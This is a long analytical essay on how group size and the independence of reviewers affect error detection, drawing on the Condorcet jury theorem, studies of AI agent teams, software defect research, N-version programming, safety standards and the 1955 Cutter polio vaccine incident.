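### Voting and shared beliefs

When nobody can prove an answer, a group may settle the question by counting opinions. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the size of the group affects the result. The jury theorem named after him assumes that each person chooses between two answers, has the same probability p of being right, and decides independently of the others. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

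**P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. As the group grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half. The table gives the chance that a majority is right, including for a mix of questions where 70% are easy (each person is right 80% of the time) and 30% are misleading (each person is right 40% of the time).

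| Voters | Each person right 60% of the time | Each person right 40% of the time | Mixture of easy and misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 73% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 71% |

A majority vote among eleven people is much more likely to be right than any one of them if each is right 60% of the time, but less likely if each is right only 40% of the time. Nobody can tell from the vote alone which case applies, because in a group of 101 about 60 people would typically agree in either case, and in the second case those 60 would be wrong.

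Shared mistakes are a serious problem for a technology that nobody understands well. Engineers in a young field often learn from the same few textbooks, papers and earlier products. If these contain a mistake, most experts may be wrong about the same question, and an organisation that consults more of them will become more confident in the wrong answer. The Mars Polar Lander reviewers, who all relied on one description of the software, made this kind of mistake.

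Such a case also breaks the theorem's assumption of independence. If 11 people all take their opinion from one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Hiring people with different training or giving members separate evidence would help more than adding people who think alike.

Mirta Galesic and colleagues (2018), in *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions*, concluded that a moderately sized group can be more accurate than either one person or a large crowd when it faces both easy and surprisingly difficult questions without knowing beforehand which it will get. As the last column of the table shows, a few voters are enough to get the easy questions nearly always right, so adding more mostly makes the group worse on the misleading ones.

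The averages in the table also count both kinds of mistake equally, though one may be worse than the other. If only the misleading questions can lead to a disaster, one person is safer than a group of 11, even though the group has the better average. An organisation that judged its committees by their average accuracy would not notice this.

Engineers settle such questions by discussing them, looking for evidence and running tests, rather than by a simple vote, and one person with a convincing demonstration can change everyone's mind. Suppose that each of 11 people has an independent 40% chance of finding the right answer and that anyone who finds it can prove it to the rest. The group then fails only if all 11 fail, so it succeeds 99.6% of the time, compared with 25% by majority vote. Groups working on letters-to-numbers problems are close to this situation.

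An organisation can get some of the same benefit without proof by letting any one person stop the work, as happens on aircraft carriers. But false alarms then increase with size. If each person independently has a 5% chance of objecting wrongly to a safe design, the chance that at least one person does so is 43% with 11 people and over 99% with 100. A large organisation that gives everyone this right therefore needs a quick way to investigate objections, or it will have trouble finishing its work.

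Discussion can also spread a mistake. People who hear several colleagues state the same belief may count each statement as separate evidence, even when the colleagues all copied one source. So I would not treat the reply as a general defence of large groups. It works when members can test each other's claims, and much less well when they can only compare opinions.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can observe this spread of mistakes closely in teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. They can run the same team hundreds of times, control who communicates with whom and read every message. Such experiments are also relevant to AI companies, where agents may take on work that employees used to do.

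*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many others adopted it. In teams that pass work along a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. In teams with more connections, an agent can receive the same error from several others, and each repetition makes the agent more likely to accept it. If one message has a 20% chance of persuading an agent, five independent messages have a 67% chance. When agents do little to correct each other early on, a single error can spread quickly through the team.

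Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarise a broader study that they and their colleagues first posted in December 2025. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work without communicating, and the system combines their results at the end.
- Centralised: a coordinating agent gives out the work and puts the results together.
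- Decentralised: the agents communicate directly and try to agree.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the work, but the agents can also communicate with each other.

The researchers tested 180 combinations of team structure, language model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in the video game Minecraft. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget, so a team could not do better merely by using more computation.

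The results varied as much as they do for people. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a centralised team 63%. On the planning task, where each step depended on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17% and 35% of the time. Communication used up effort that the agents needed for the task.

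Kim and Liu also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They interpret this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and credit the centralised teams' coordinator with catching mistakes before they spread. The figures can't mean that teams failed 17 or 4 times as often as a single agent. Banu (2026) quotes both figures in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*.

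An early version of the study defined error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. Single agents failed about 53% of the time, so even a team that always failed would score less than 2. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Under Banu's theorem, amplification cannot exceed the number of agents, which was usually three or four in these teams.

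A later version kept the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 but presented them as a measure taken from the record of the agents' work, separate from the rate of failure on whole tasks. In that version's analysis, the measure did not significantly predict a team's success after allowing for other features of its coordination. When the researchers expanded the study from 180 combinations to 260 and from four sets of tasks to six, the share of the variation in performance that their statistical model explained fell from 51% to 37%.

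The headline figures therefore overstate the case for a coordinator, though there is still some case for one. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Teams also made errors that a single agent cannot, such as misunderstanding a message or disagreeing about who should do what. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication.

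The models date from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The result that held up best in the later version was that extra agents helped little when one agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. Agents based on the same model may also share its blind spots, as engineers with the same training do. If so, a coordinator based on the same model will miss some of their errors when it checks their work.

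### From an hour to several years

Developing a new technology takes years, and team size can affect the schedule. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, studied whether people foresee how much extra labour a larger team needs. The number of pairs of members who may have to keep each other informed grows faster than the team, from 6 in a team of four to 66 in a team of 12.

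In one experiment, 34 teams of two and 33 teams of four each built a LEGO figure from 50 pieces. The teams of four finished sooner, in about 13 minutes instead of 18, but used an average of 53 person-minutes of labour, compared with 36 for the pairs. Other students, whose bonus depended on their accuracy, predicted how much labour the teams would use. They underestimated it by 13 person-minutes for the pairs and by 23 for the teams of four.

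In a second experiment, which used a 188-piece set, teams of four needed 54% more labour than pairs. Outsiders predicted no significant difference, and the people who were about to build the set also underestimated the effect of team size.

Staats and colleagues then examined 1,118 projects at a software company. The median project had 12 people and took about six months, and the largest had 151 people. Sales staff, not the teams, had estimated the work. Teams with about 18 more people overran their estimates by about 3.5 percentage points more. This difference is small, and some managers may have added people because a project was already late, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded people who joined near the end.

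None of these measurements is a count of dangerous faults in a finished product. They relate to safety indirectly, because a team that needs more time than its managers planned may have to choose between missing a deadline and cutting testing. A small organisation has fewer people to coordinate but may be less able to survive a delay.

Longer experiments could also give different results. Mao and colleagues expected larger teams to gain more if they had longer to divide the work. The volunteer organisation that mapped the real typhoon began as a single group of generalists and over several years developed separate teams for finding reports, locating events and checking the results. But an hour is also too short for a team to become complacent, lose its experienced members or forget why an earlier colleague added a safeguard.

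The experiments also give people quicker and better feedback than developers get. The LEGO builders learned at once if their model was wrong and could correct it. Researchers could find the crisis mappers' errors afterwards by checking the sources. A developer may wait years for such feedback, and by then the people who made the error may have moved on. A team's success on a task with a known answer is also poor evidence that it can find hazards nobody has described.

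Finally, 32 people make a large team but a tiny organisation, so the experiments provide little evidence about organisations of thousands, where a mistake can arise because two teams each understand their own part and neither understands how the parts fit together. The results on small groups apply to organisations of almost any size, because a start-up of 30 people can put three of them on a hard problem just as a company of 30,000 can. The larger company can also spare a second group of three to check the first group's work.

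## Software: more programmers, more reviewers and shared mistakes

Software developers record their work in unusual detail. A version-control system, the database where programmers store a program as they write it, logs every change and who made it, and bug reports later show which parts failed. Researchers can therefore compare parts of a product that many people worked on with parts that few did. If one company made the product, everyone also had the same employer and deadline, which removes some of the differences that make organisations hard to compare. But these studies measure the number of people per component, not the size of the organisation.

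### Windows Vista and the Linux kernel

Programmers disagree about whether extra people help. Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that every newcomer needs training and is one more person to keep informed, so the extra communication can cancel the benefit of dividing the work.

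*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined Windows Vista, which several thousand engineers wrote. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system. For each binary, the researchers calculated eight measures of how Microsoft had organised the work, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those engineers had since left the company, how many edits it had received, and how many parts of the company had each made at least a tenth of the edits.

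They then used two-thirds of the binaries to build a statistical model, and tested whether it could predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits, and compared the result with models based on more traditional information about the code:

| Information in the model | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that the model flagged |
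|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the work | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependence on other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

How a company divides its work is therefore a good predictor of where its product will fail. However, the model combines all eight measures, so it gives no separate estimate for the number of engineers. One of the eight, the number of edits, describes the code as much as the organisation, and the model based on the amount of change also uses it.

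The same study shows that a large company may bring little experience to a particular task, even when it has a long record with that kind of product, as Microsoft did. An average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that had been part of an earlier version of Windows. Only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, and 14 had not contributed code to any earlier release.

Meneely and Williams (2009) looked for a similar pattern in security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Meneely updated the data in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), which covers 10,454 files that 557 developers had changed in the 16 months before a release. Of these files, 284 turned out to have a security flaw. An average of 5.0 developers had changed each flawed file, compared with 2.2 for the others. Of the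 files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% had a flaw, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

Fewer than a tenth of the flawed files were heavily shared, so a developer who checked only heavily shared files would miss most of the flawed ones. The association also appeared in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a network traffic analyser with only 19 developers. Williams (2020) gives a smaller figure for a lower cut-off: files that six or more developers had changed were four times as likely to have a flaw.

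None of this shows that the extra people caused the flaws. Important and complicated files attract more people and would probably contain more flaws whoever wrote them, and Meneely's comparison did not control for the length or complexity of the files. Suppose every 1,000 lines of code have a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. A file of 300 lines then has a 0.3% chance of containing one, and a file of 10,000 lines nearly 10%. If the long file needs ten programmers and the short one needs two, the number of programmers will predict flaws very well, even though the error rate per line is the same. Programmers may also start working on a file because they have heard that it is insecure, and attackers look hardest at the files that matter most.

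*Don't Touch My Code!* (Wilson, 2011) reviews research by Christian Bird and colleagues that linked failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7 binaries to how many of each binary's contributors had little expertise in it. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023), this link remained after the researchers controlled for the binary's size, its complexity and how much it had changed. But when other researchers repeated the analysis on open-source projects, they found no correlation between ownership of a file and its defects.

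Later results are just as mixed. Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, analysed nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian healthcare-software company whose code 52 developers had worked on. They found no strong link between the number of developers who changed a file and its number of bugs. *Code Ownership* (2024) lists earlier studies on both sides and suggests that they may disagree partly because some measure contributions by counting changes and others by counting lines.

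*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (2014) covered 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have a security flaw, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Perhaps each reviewer left the work to the others, or perhaps people asked for more reviewers when a change looked dangerous. Files were less likely to have a flaw if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed one. This suggests that reviewers' experience with security flaws matters more than the number of reviewers, and a small organisation may be able to find one experienced reviewer.

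### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An experimenter can remove the confounder by asking everyone to write the same program. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing this to make software safer, a method called N-version programming. Several people or teams write separate programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and accepts the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

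Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Nancy Leveson later became a critic of high-reliability theory. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check a set of radar points against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether the points could fit inside a circle of a given radius.

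The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran each program on a million further inputs and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. The inputs represented unusual radar events, and the researchers estimated that a million of them would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

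The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On the same assumption, their individual failure rates imply that three or more programs should have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

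About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, the specification required a program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees (the other two points are on the same side) or 180 degrees (they are on opposite sides). More than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds numbers.

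### Why separate teams make the same mistake

People can make the same mistake without communicating, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

A theory that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 makes this precise. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on it. If two people write their programs separately, the probability that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

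**probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because all the failures are among the hard inputs.

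Testing may not expose these faults, because the people who write the tests find the same cases difficult. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cites a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. The problem is probably worse for a new technology, whose developers do not yet know which cases are hard.

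### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

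Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA researchers had not published the data needed to test whether failures were independent. The failure rates that UCLA experiments had reported were much higher than those of the programs described as casual. The six-language experiment also used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to produce different designs.

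The critics' objection to using students was stronger, though the UCLA experiments used students too. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but they would not necessarily have fewer in common. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

NASA had run a similar study with four universities before Knight and Leveson published their reply. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues later published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). The study's 20 programs did not fail independently either, although the research team included one of Avizienis's former students. This settles the narrow question of independence fairly well, at least for small programs written by students.

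In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three programs, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. Voting therefore reduced failures roughly 18-fold, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that separate versions were useless. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold, to about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

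The gap matters most where the required reliability is too high to test. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be very rare, which engineers often interpret as less than one per billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separate programs fail independently at this level of reliability, and that engineers have no good reason to assume they do.

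### AI programmers repeat the experiment

AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. At least two of these programs then failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

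Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, so buying an AI system from a second company does not guarantee an independent second opinion.

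Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed an average of 131 times, compared with 387 for single programs. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a developer who had known to choose Codex would not have needed a vote.

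### The beta-factor model

Engineers need a way to allow for shared failures when they calculate the reliability of a system. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s. It divides failures into two kinds. A fraction β of them have a shared cause that defeats every safeguard at once, and the rest occur independently. If each of k checks misses a share m of errors, then the share that all of them miss is approximately:

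**βm + ((1 − β)m)ᵏ**

Suppose that each of three checks misses 30% of errors and that a fifth of those misses have a cause shared by all three. The checks then all miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of errors because of the shared cause, and another 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 1.4% independently. Together they miss about 7.4% of errors, compared with 2.7% if all misses were independent.

| Number of checks | Errors that all miss, if misses are independent | Errors that all miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
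|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.0% |

After the third check, adding more of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Reducing the shared part, β, is far more effective. If β falls from 20% to 10%, three checks miss 5.0% of errors, which is lower than any number of checks could achieve with β at 20%.

Shared misses can reverse the comparison between the small and large developers in the earlier example. With independent checks, the large developer's ten errors fell to 0.27, below the small developer's 0.6. If a fifth of misses share a cause, the large developer's figure rises to 0.74, and the small developer has the safer product. The large developer keeps its advantage only if less than about 14% of misses share a cause.

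Even a small β matters when each safeguard is very reliable. In the 1986 experiment, the average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, which implies a β of about 0.02. That is about 35 times as many joint failures as would be expected if the programs failed independently. For identical copies of one program, β is close to 1 for any fault in the code.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so a sufficiently different extra check may help more than the table suggests. Finding a value for β is a larger problem. For electronic hardware, engineers can estimate it from failure records, and they usually choose a few per cent. Nobody has similar records for people who review a new technology, so the value of 20% is only an illustration.

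### Independence in engineering standards

Safety standards generally specify who may check the work, and require more separation between reviewers and developers as the hazard grows. They do not usually require developers to calculate how often reviewers make the same mistake.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels. A level 1 system that acts only in emergencies may fail up to one time in ten when somebody needs it, while a level 4 system must fail less than once in 10,000 times. The standard requires an assessment of whether the system is safe, and sets a minimum degree of independence for the assessor:

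| Safety integrity level | Who must assess the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | A separate person |
| 2 | A separate person or a separate department |
| 3 | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the standard favours the more independent assessor if the developer lacks experience with similar designs, the design is complex or the technology is new. The developer's size does not itself affect how independent the assessor must be.

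DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, classifies software by the worst result of a failure. A failure in level A software could cause a crash, while one in level D software would have only minor effects. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A, 30 of which require independence, and 26 for level D, two of which require it. For most of these, independence means only that somebody other than the author, or a suitable tool, verifies the work. A team of two could meet that requirement by checking each other's code, although the aviation regulator also oversees the process.

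A small firm can usually find a separate person to assess its work, but a firm of ten has no meaningfully separate department, so for more hazardous systems it must pay an outsider. IEC 61508 provides for this. The cost is proportionally greater for the small firm. Six months of an outside engineer's time equals 5% of a year's work for a firm of ten, but 0.005% for a firm of 10,000. Even if the larger firm's product took 20 times as long to assess, the figure would be only 0.1%. An assessor who depends on a few clients may also hesitate to fail one of them.

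A large firm can often meet the requirement with its own staff. IEC 61508 allows part of the same company to count as a separate organisation if it has its own management and resources. But a separate department may work from the same design documents and ultimately report to the same chief executive. It then formally satisfies the standard while sharing many of the developers' blind spots. Outsiders can share them too. The students came from separate universities in Virginia and California, but Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis that every shared fault involved programs from both.

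An independent reviewer may also be less competent, especially when few people outside the developer understand the technology. Suppose that a first reviewer misses 30% of errors and the developer can choose the second. A colleague would also miss 30%. If a fifth of the colleague's misses came from blind spots shared with the first reviewer and the rest were independent, 11.8% of errors would get past both. An outsider might share none of those blind spots but miss half of all errors because the technology is unfamiliar, in which case 15% would get past both. With these figures, the outsider is the better choice only if shared blind spots cause more than about 39% of the colleague's misses.

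## The 1955 polio vaccine: several manufacturers, one new process

In April 1955, American companies began to supply the first licensed vaccine against polio, a viral disease that can paralyse or kill. Within a few weeks, five companies of different sizes had supplied vaccine for more than five million people, all using the method developed by the virologist Jonas Salk and working under the same government requirements. The vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories, gave people polio. Developers of different sizes can rarely be compared in this way, because they usually make different products.

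### Salk's method and its mistaken assumption

The manufacturers grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, filtered the liquid and kept it warm with formaldehyde for several days so that the virus could no longer infect anyone. Too little treatment left live virus in the vaccine, while too much destroyed the features that the immune system learns to recognise and made the vaccine useless.

Salk relied mainly on this treatment, rather than on tests of the finished vaccine, to make it safe. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, explain the reasoning. For the first two or three days, while there was still enough live virus to measure, its logarithm fell in a straight line. In their example, half a cubic centimetre (cc) starts with a million infectious doses and has one left after two and a half days:

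**log₁₀(infectious doses in half a cc) = 6 − 2.4 × days**

If the line continued, six days of treatment would leave one infectious dose in 125 million cc, and each injection was 1 cc. Salk wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement "guarantees absolute safety".

The straight line depends on formaldehyde reaching every virus particle equally easily. But the filters had not removed all the monkey-cell debris, and some of the virus was probably inside clumps of protein. According to the trade publication PharmTech, Salk realised soon after the outbreak that the debris had shielded virus from the formaldehyde.

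The prediction fails if even a tiny fraction of the virus particles is protected from the formaldehyde. Cornfield and colleagues modelled a liquid in which about one particle in 100 million is protected. (They wrote one in a million, but their curve fits the smaller fraction.) For the first two and a half days, the measurements look almost the same as they would with no protected particles. The live virus then levels off at one infectious dose per 50 cc, so about one injection in 50 would contain an infectious dose, however long the treatment lasted.

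Factory records confirmed that the early measurements were a poor guide. Manufacturers tested and released the vaccine in lots, each made by combining separately treated batches of the three types of poliovirus. Five successive lots from one manufacturer contained 104 batches, 12 of which still had live virus when the treatment should have killed it all. Cornfield and colleagues compared these 12 with 17 that had passed and found no apparent difference in how their early curves bent.

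### The outbreak

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine had worked in a large field trial, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. By 26 April, health officials knew of six suspected polio cases among people who had recently received Cutter's vaccine. The next day, the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw it, and the company alerted its distributors within an hour. By then about 400,000 people had received it.

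Paralysis usually began in the limb that had received the injection, which was strong evidence against coincidence. Several cases also occurred in Idaho, where there was no other polio at the time.

The epidemiologists Alexander Langmuir and Neal Nathanson investigated for the federal government. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, which they wrote with Hall, reports 204 cases counted by late October, including 158 with paralysis and 11 deaths. Only 79 of these patients had received the vaccine, while 105 were relatives of vaccinated people and 20 had caught the virus elsewhere in the community.

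The count later rose. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine, and *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, an account from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives a total of 260. PharmTech's estimate of 70,000 mild cases is far higher because most people who catch polio are never diagnosed.

Some lots were much worse than others. Two together led to 67 cases from 44,000 injections, while another led to none from 34,000. TIME reported that the official investigation linked six of Cutter's 17 lots to an abnormal number of cases. Laboratories eventually found live virus in all six.

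### How the five manufacturers compared

Two of the five manufacturers, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly, had been making experimental vaccine with Salk since the autumn of 1953. Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore joined in early 1954, and all three produced lots that passed the tests for that year's field trial. But the charity that ran the trial, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, used vaccine only from Parke-Davis and Lilly, the two largest producers, to limit variation.

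The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) gives the number of people who received each company's vaccine and the cases among them up to 21 May. It also compares the cases among children vaccinated at school clinics with the number expected from the previous five years:

| Manufacturer | Supplied the 1954 trial | People vaccinated | Paralytic cases among them | All cases at school clinics (expected) | Evidence of live virus in vaccine given to the public |
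|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | Yes | 2,514,000 | 10 | 29 (24) | No clear evidence |
| Parke-Davis | Yes | 1,234,000 | 2 | 2 (3) | No clear evidence |
| Wyeth | No | 776,000 | 7 | 11 (2) | Strong but indirect, for one lot |
| Pitman-Moore | No | 461,000 | 0 | 2 (2) | No clear evidence |
| Cutter | No | 409,000 | 59 | 35 (5) | Found in all six suspect lots |

There were about 14 paralytic cases per 100,000 recipients of Cutter's vaccine, roughly 38 times the combined rate for the other four manufacturers. These figures include cases unrelated to the vaccine, which probably make up most of Lilly's, since much of its vaccine went to southern states where the polio season had begun.

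The number of people vaccinated is only a rough guide to organisation size, because a large company can make a small amount of one product. *Vaccine Hesitancy* describes Cutter as a small, family-owned company. It dated from 1897, however, and had already made several vaccines for animals.

Wyeth's vaccine probably caused polio as well. *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955), a report marked "for official use only", examined lot 236 of the vaccine. Maryland had 25 reported polio cases in 12 weeks. Fifteen were among people who had received vaccine from lot 236 or had been in contact with someone who had, and six belonged to a cluster that began with one child's Cutter injection. Only four had no known connection with a vaccine, and there should have been many more of these if polio had been spreading naturally. The report concluded that only live virus in the vaccine could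 explain the 15 cases.

The evidence against lot 236 is weaker than the evidence against Cutter's vaccine. Laboratories tested the lot extensively and never found live virus, and paralysis began in the injected arm in only two of the eight paralysed children who had received it. Langmuir and colleagues reported only a "strong suspicion" when they published their findings the following January. But the Maryland pattern is hard to explain otherwise. There were about 14 cases per 100,000 injections of the lot there, compared with 152 for Cutter's two worst lots.

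According to PharmTech, Cutter's lawyers later showed a jury that all five manufacturers had struggled to kill the virus. In March 1954, before the field trial, government tests found live virus in two of the first six lots, and the manufacturers' own tests found it in two more. In May 1955, two companies that had made a long series of good lots suddenly could not get consistent results. The Public Health Service did not name them, and its published summary does not say how many lots each company had discarded. The companies may therefore have differed more in how often they caught bad vaccine than in how often they made it.

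### What a small sample can miss

A laboratory destroys the vaccine it tests, so it can test only part of each lot. If a lot contains m live particles per cc, spread at random, and the laboratory tests v cc, the chance that the sample contains none is:

**probability of missing the virus = e^(−mv)**

The table applies this formula to samples of two sizes, assuming that the test detects every live particle in the sample:

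| Live particles per litre | Injections with live virus, per 100,000 | Chance of passing a 500 cc test | Chance of passing a 1,500 cc test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 8% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 100 | 61% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95% | 86% |

A test of 500 cc would therefore usually reject a badly contaminated lot but pass one in which ten injections in every 100,000 contained live virus. Testing three times as much vaccine would hardly improve the chance of catching such a lot. A test may also miss virus particles in the sample, for example if a clump of protein keeps the virus from growing in the laboratory but breaks down in the body. But most people who swallow the virus do not become seriously ill, and a single injected particle may not always cause disease either.

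Besides small samples, insensitive test methods may have helped Cutter's bad lots pass. After the outbreak, laboratories retested 16 of its lots using less than six litres of vaccine in total, or under 400 cc per lot. They detected live virus in all six suspect lots and in two others. The retests included some on monkeys treated with cortisone to make them more sensitive to the virus, so better methods probably helped detect it, as well as larger samples.

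### Why Cutter?

Size alone is a weak explanation for which manufacturers released dangerous vaccine. Pitman-Moore supplied only slightly more vaccine than Cutter, and none of its recipients had developed paralysis by 21 May. Wyeth supplied nearly twice as much as Cutter but still probably released a dangerous lot. The two largest producers had clean records, but they also had the most experience with this vaccine, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of experience.

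Inexperience explains the results slightly better, because it plausibly mattered that Parke-Davis and Lilly had spent longer learning how the process went wrong. But Pitman-Moore had no more part in the trial than Cutter did, and five companies are a very small sample. If the two that released live virus had been picked at random from the five, there would still be a 30% chance that both were among the three that had not supplied the trial. The launch records of new rockets provide a much larger sample of inexperienced developers.

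Differences in method may also have mattered. Gavi's book review *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit* says that Offit traced the main flaw to a change in filtration at more than one company. Other features of Cutter's production made its vaccine by far the most dangerous.

Carelessness is a less convincing explanation. The Surgeon General said investigators had found no evidence of deliberate shortcuts. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal upheld a jury's decision that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate two children, because it had sold a vaccine that caused polio. This is another case in which a developer could follow the specification and still make an unsafe product.

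Poor sharing of information helped keep the fault in that specification hidden. Manufacturers had to send the government records only of the lots they wanted to release, not of those they had discarded. A company that made 20 lots and threw away six would have looked the same as one that made 14 lots without a failure. All six licensed companies presented their full records to a government committee only in May 1955, after the outbreak. The companies could cooperate when they recognised a problem, as in November 1954, when they met to discuss a preservative that was weakening the vaccine.

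Federal oversight also weakened just as production expanded. For the 1954 trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory all had to test each lot. In 1955 the government released most lots after reading the manufacturer's records. It completed its own laboratory-culture tests on only about half of them before release, and its monkey tests on just six. According to TIME, the official investigation found "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's safety tests.

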